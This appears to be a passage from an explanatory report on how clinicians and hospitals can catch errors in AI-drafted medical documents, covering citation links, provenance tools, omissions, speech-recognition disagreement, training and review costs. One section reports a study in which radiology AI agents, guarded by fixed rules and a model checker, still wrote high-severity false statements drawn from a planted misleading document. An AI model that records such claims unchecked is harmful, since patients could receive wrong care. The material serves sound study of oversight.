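detection rate = (share of errors flagged × detection when flagged) + (share not flagged × detection when green)

In an invented example, reviewers working without a warning light catch 60% of 50 errors and miss 20. With a light that flags some errors and marks others green, they catch 90% of the flagged errors but only 20% of those marked green.

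| Errors flagged by the light | Flagged errors caught | Green errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 36 | 2 | 12 |
| 20 of 50 | 18 | 6 | 26 |

With these detection rates, the light has to flag more than 57% of the errors to help reviewers catch more overall. A hospital could measure both rates with a seeded-error test that includes some errors marked green. It should also check whether the serious errors are among those marked green, because a light could raise the average detection rate and still make serious errors harder to catch.

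### Source links and false reassurance

A source link can reassure people in much the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, first on their own. They then saw an answer from a tool that used the model Llama-4 Scout, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether each citation supported the tool's answer, they could change their own.

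Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their responses depended heavily on whether at least one citation seemed to support the tool.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the tool | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, tool right: physician adopted the tool's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
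| Physician right, tool wrong: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians usually had good reason to believe an answer that a citation supported. Among questions that three physicians rated, the tool was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when most did not. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

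Those cases are few, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in the citation. The questions also tested medical knowledge, while someone reviewing a draft has to compare it with a particular patient's record.

The same problem could easily arise with a draft. In the cleaning procedure, a link beside "soak for 10 minutes" might open the existing procedure for the similar vessel, where the soaking time really is 10 minutes. Clicking the link would then make a reviewer more confident in the wrong soaking time.

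### Do people open the links?

Chanda and colleagues required physicians to judge the citations, but reviewers at work can ignore citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and recorded how often they hovered over or clicked on a reference. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

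Results from twelve students answering questions about autumn leaves are a poor guide to how doctors behave when signing notes. Hospitals do not appear to have published comparable click counts, but a GPT-4o experiment by Verma and colleagues gives some indication. When its eight physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions, although it included references to the original notes. The references were at the bottom, and one suggestion was to show the source when the reader hovers over a reference, to avoid scrolling down each time.

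Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a more convenient design between November 2023 and January 2024. Clicking on a sentence in the summary opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. The 46 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors, and one author works for a company that makes summaries of medical records.

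The software finds the matching sentence much as a document-library search finds a passage, by comparing meanings as lists of numbers. It calculates how closely the summary sentence (*a*) resembles each sentence in the note (*b*):

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The tool links each claim to the sentence with the highest similarity score and counts the match as verified if the score is at least 0.70. But a similar sentence may not support the claim. "The patient has type 2 diabetes" and "The patient's brother has type 2 diabetes" could score highly because they share most of their words. A doctor who reads the highlighted sentence would see the mistake, but one who trusts the "verified" category might not.

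After AI summaries edited by its residents turned out to contain more errors than edited summaries written by clinicians, NYU Langone linked every fact to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with the links in place.

### Why links don't reveal omissions

A draft can leave out a fact even if every sentence links correctly to its source, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. In August and September 2024, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected 147 written comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of real records. Missing information came up 46 times, and hallucinations or other errors only five times. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the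 notes it summarised did.

The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could read only a few notes at a time. Current models can read far more, so some of these omissions should now be avoidable.

Stanford's MedAgentBrief, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided a link for every statement and an automatic check for hallucinations. In a 10-week pilot with 11 hospital physicians, described by TechTarget, omissions were still far more common than invented content. According to Epocrates, many of the missing items concerned events after the overnight draft, test results stored outside the notes, or details that the model had not treated as important. Links for the statements in a draft can't help reviewers find these omissions. The pilot didn't include a version without links and checks, so it doesn't show how much they contributed to the low rate of invented content.

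A fixed list of required items may help reviewers notice omissions. Verma and colleagues used a template of facts that matter in heart failure, such as earlier heart procedures. The model first searched the notes for each item, then wrote the summary from what it found. If a tool also displays the items it could not find, the reviewer can look for them in the record. Physicians rated 89.7% of the summaries very or somewhat comprehensive, but the experiment didn't compare them with summaries made without the template. A template also can't include every unusual fact that might matter for a particular patient.

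### Disagreement between speech-recognition models

Software could pick out the passages of a recording most worth replaying. In *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) ran eight speech-recognition systems on 50 clips of medical teaching videos, a little over eight hours in total. Software lined up the transcripts word by word and counted how many systems agreed on each word. A biomedical engineer then listened to the clips and corrected the transcripts, which showed where the real errors were.

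| Flag a word if this many systems agree | Words flagged | Errors found | Flagged words that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 2.8% | about 25% | 56% |
| 5 or fewer | 18.1% | 81.9% | about 29% |
| 6 or fewer | 28.6% | 93.7% | about 21% |

The first threshold gives a reviewer little to check but flags only a quarter of the errors. The third flags nearly all of them, but most of the words it flags are correct. It would flag about 570 words in a 2,000-word consultation. A clinician would not have time to replay all of those passages after every visit, so a clinic might apply the threshold only to words in certain categories, such as drugs, doses and negations. Karbalaie and colleagues did not test this.

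Disagreement can't reveal an error when all the systems produce the same wrong word, as all eight did in 78 of the 4,914 errors (1.6%). Nothing in the transcript would distinguish those words from correct ones. Karbalaie and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of passages where the systems agree.

The results probably look better than they would in a clinic. The clips had a single speaker giving a prepared talk, and the researchers chose the last two thresholds after seeing the results. Only one person corrected the transcripts, with some help from the version most systems agreed on. The method can't detect mistakes that a language model makes after the transcript is finished. Even if eight systems all transcribe "My sister had a clot in her leg" correctly, the model can still write in the note that the patient had the clot.

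### Fixed rules and a model checker

Automatic checks can also examine what an AI tool is about to write. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested such checks in October 2026 with six AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The agents read invented patient records and wrote three kinds of document: a summary of who had heard about an urgent finding, the radiology part of a draft for a cancer meeting, and the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

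The researchers wrote 48 scenarios and made a second version of 43 of them, with a plausible but misleading statement in one document. For example, a transfer letter might give the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three arrangements, for a total of 1,638 attempts, or "episodes".

The first arrangement applied only basic checks, such as whether the agent had permission to act. The second added 11 fixed rules, including one requiring the cited source to exist and be current. The third also had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, compare each proposed entry with the available documents. If a check blocked an entry, the system gave the agent the reason and let it revise the entry.

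In one episode, a CT scan showed a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had told the treating doctor. The agent recorded this correctly, but it also listed a finding from the previous day's X-ray as "communicated in person", which could have suggested that someone had already passed on the CT results. A fixed rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the statement and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

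A high-severity error was one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a high-severity error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 12.7% to 26.2% |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 11.0% to 22.3% |
| Fixed rules and model checker | 13.2% | 8.0% to 18.4% |

These intervals overlap a good deal, but the checks could still have had an effect. Much of the uncertainty comes from some scenarios being harder than others. Every arrangement faced the same scenarios, so comparing the arrangements within each scenario removes most of that variation. In this comparison, rules and checker together reduced the rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5). The rules alone reduced it by 2.8 points, but the interval runs from a 6.1-point fall to a 0.5-point rise, so their separate effect is uncertain.

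These averages across the six agents come from an exploratory analysis. The planned analyses looked at each agent separately, and none showed a clear effect. The choice of agent seemed to matter more than the checks, since with permissions alone, error rates ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. A Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have favoured the Claude agent.

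With both kinds of check, 17.4% of the episodes with a misleading document still ended in a high-severity error. Across all arrangements, the agents usually opened the misleading document, and 58% of the high-severity false statements in these episodes cited it as their source. A reviewer who followed the citation would find text that matched the error. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the agents did not reduce errors further, possibly because a plausible false statement in a real document gives even a capable model little reason to object.

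The checks also produced many false alarms. Of the 595 entries blocked by the rules and checker together, 404 (68%) would have been acceptable. The agents could keep revising such entries, but a doctor who saw two false alarms for every correct alert might begin to dismiss them all.

No human reviewed the agents' work, so the study doesn't show how many errors would have remained after sign-off. If each document had at most one high-severity error and a reviewer caught 60% of these errors under any arrangement, 7.8% of documents would still contain one with permissions only, and 5.3% with both checks. But a reviewer who knows that software has already checked a document might read it less carefully. If that reviewer caught only 40% of the errors, 7.9% of documents with both checks would still contain one, about the same as with permissions only, and the checks would have achieved nothing.

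### Training

Physicians needed at least 10 hours of AI training to take part in the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Like the 2025 trial of flawed advice, this one had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. It does show that trained physicians can do better with warning cues than without them.

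A hospital could find out whether training improves how well staff check AI answers by giving them a seeded-error test before the training and another some months later. Course completions are easy to count, but they don't measure how well people check. At Stanford, for example, 1,075 people completed the training video for the record-search tool ChatEHR in the first three months after its full launch in September 2025, according to Shah Lab.

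The content of the training probably matters too. William Small of NYU Langone wants users to know which types of error AI makes and how convincing its text can be. A course built around errors from the hospital's own audits would fit this advice better than a general warning that AI can be wrong. But staff may learn to look only for the errors the course covers, and a model update may introduce different ones.

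### Time, second reviewers and blocked drafts

The protected review time that Atiku recommends would add up to 40 minutes a day for a reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 20 notes. Extra time can help reviewers catch omissions, which links and fact-checkers mostly don't reveal, but only if reviewers spend it comparing the draft with its source.

Time to review a document also helps some people more than others. Atiku and colleagues describe a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the new medicines but left out the reason for the dose of an anticonvulsant, whether the patient had had a seizure, and whether anyone planned to reduce the drug. The doctor who signed the summary could perhaps have added this in a minute, but the receiving clinician had to reconstruct it from the records.

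A second reviewer costs less if they check only the parts where errors do the most harm. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, errors were concentrated in allergies, medicines, patients' identities and physical examinations. A pharmacist could check the allergies and medicines against the recording and the patient's record. The dictation study indirectly supports using a second reviewer, because transcriptionists removed most of the serious errors before the doctors saw the text. However, the doctor may stop checking medicines because the pharmacist will do it.

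Blocking keeps a draft out of the record until someone approves it, much as Ontario's privacy commissioner has recommended. A policy analysis cited by Karbalaie and colleagues also advises hospitals to turn off automatic acceptance and require active review of diagnoses and billing. Blocking stops drafts that nobody has opened, but a hurried doctor can still approve a draft without reading it. It can also delay care if a colleague needs the note before the doctor has approved it.

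### What each extra error caught costs

These methods take very different amounts of staff time. In another invented example, a clinic's 1,000 notes contain 50 serious errors, and reviewers catch 30. The clinic considers three ways to catch some of the other 20.

| Method | Staff time | Extra errors caught | Time per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more minute of review for every note | 1,000 minutes | 5 | 200 minutes |
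| A second person checks allergies and medicines for one minute per note | 1,000 minutes | 6 | 167 minutes |
| A model checker flags 60 passages, and staff spend two minutes on each | 120 minutes | 8 | 15 minutes |

The example assumes that a third of the checker's flags are correct, roughly as in the radiology study, and that reviewers would have caught 12 of those 20 errors anyway. The checker looks by far the cheapest because staff read only the flagged passages. But the clinic also has to pay for the software and repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model. If the remaining errors are mostly omissions, which the checker can't detect, the clinic may still need one of the slower methods.

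Computing time can also matter. In the radiology study, adding both checks increased the average time Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed per episode from 25 to 30 seconds. For Qwen3.8-27B, which ran on a local computer, the average rose from 348 to 481 seconds. These times don't include the checker's own running time. A few extra minutes matter if a doctor is waiting to sign a note, but not if software prepares the draft overnight.

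### When writing is quicker than checking

Sometimes the best way to avoid errors in AI drafts is to write the text without AI. A simple comparison helps to identify these cases:

time with AI = time to check + (share of drafts that need correcting × time to correct one)

Suppose a doctor can write a short patient history in five minutes. If checking an AI draft takes three minutes, and 40% of drafts need another two minutes of correction, the average time per draft is 3.8 minutes. If a proper check against the record takes five minutes, the average rises to 5.8 minutes, and the draft no longer saves time.

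*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which GPT-4o prepared histories of breast cancer patients from PDF records. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases, and 45% of the summaries were not thorough enough. The pilot did not clearly show that the tool reduced mental effort.

Drafts can also create unnecessary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 healthcare staff in New York City between October 2023 and August 2024. Their system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Overall, staff used 19.4% of the drafts. If they spent 10 seconds reading each of the 800 unneeded drafts per 1,000 messages, it would take them more than two hours. Drafting replies only on request would avoid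 most of that work.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends matching the amount of oversight to the risk of the task. It puts chart summaries and patient-education drafts in a green zone, where ordinary professional review is enough. Replies to patients and medication summaries are in a yellow zone, which calls for local testing, mandatory review and an audit trail. The zones are a sensible starting point, but they can understate a task's risk. A chart summary usually includes the patient's medicines, and omitting one can be as dangerous as omitting it from a medication summary.

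An organisation can also keep AI out of just part of a document. In the cleaning procedure, the template could leave the soaking time blank, so the engineer has to take it from the cleaning study and record the page number. The engineer could still copy the wrong figure, but the quality unit would know where to check it.
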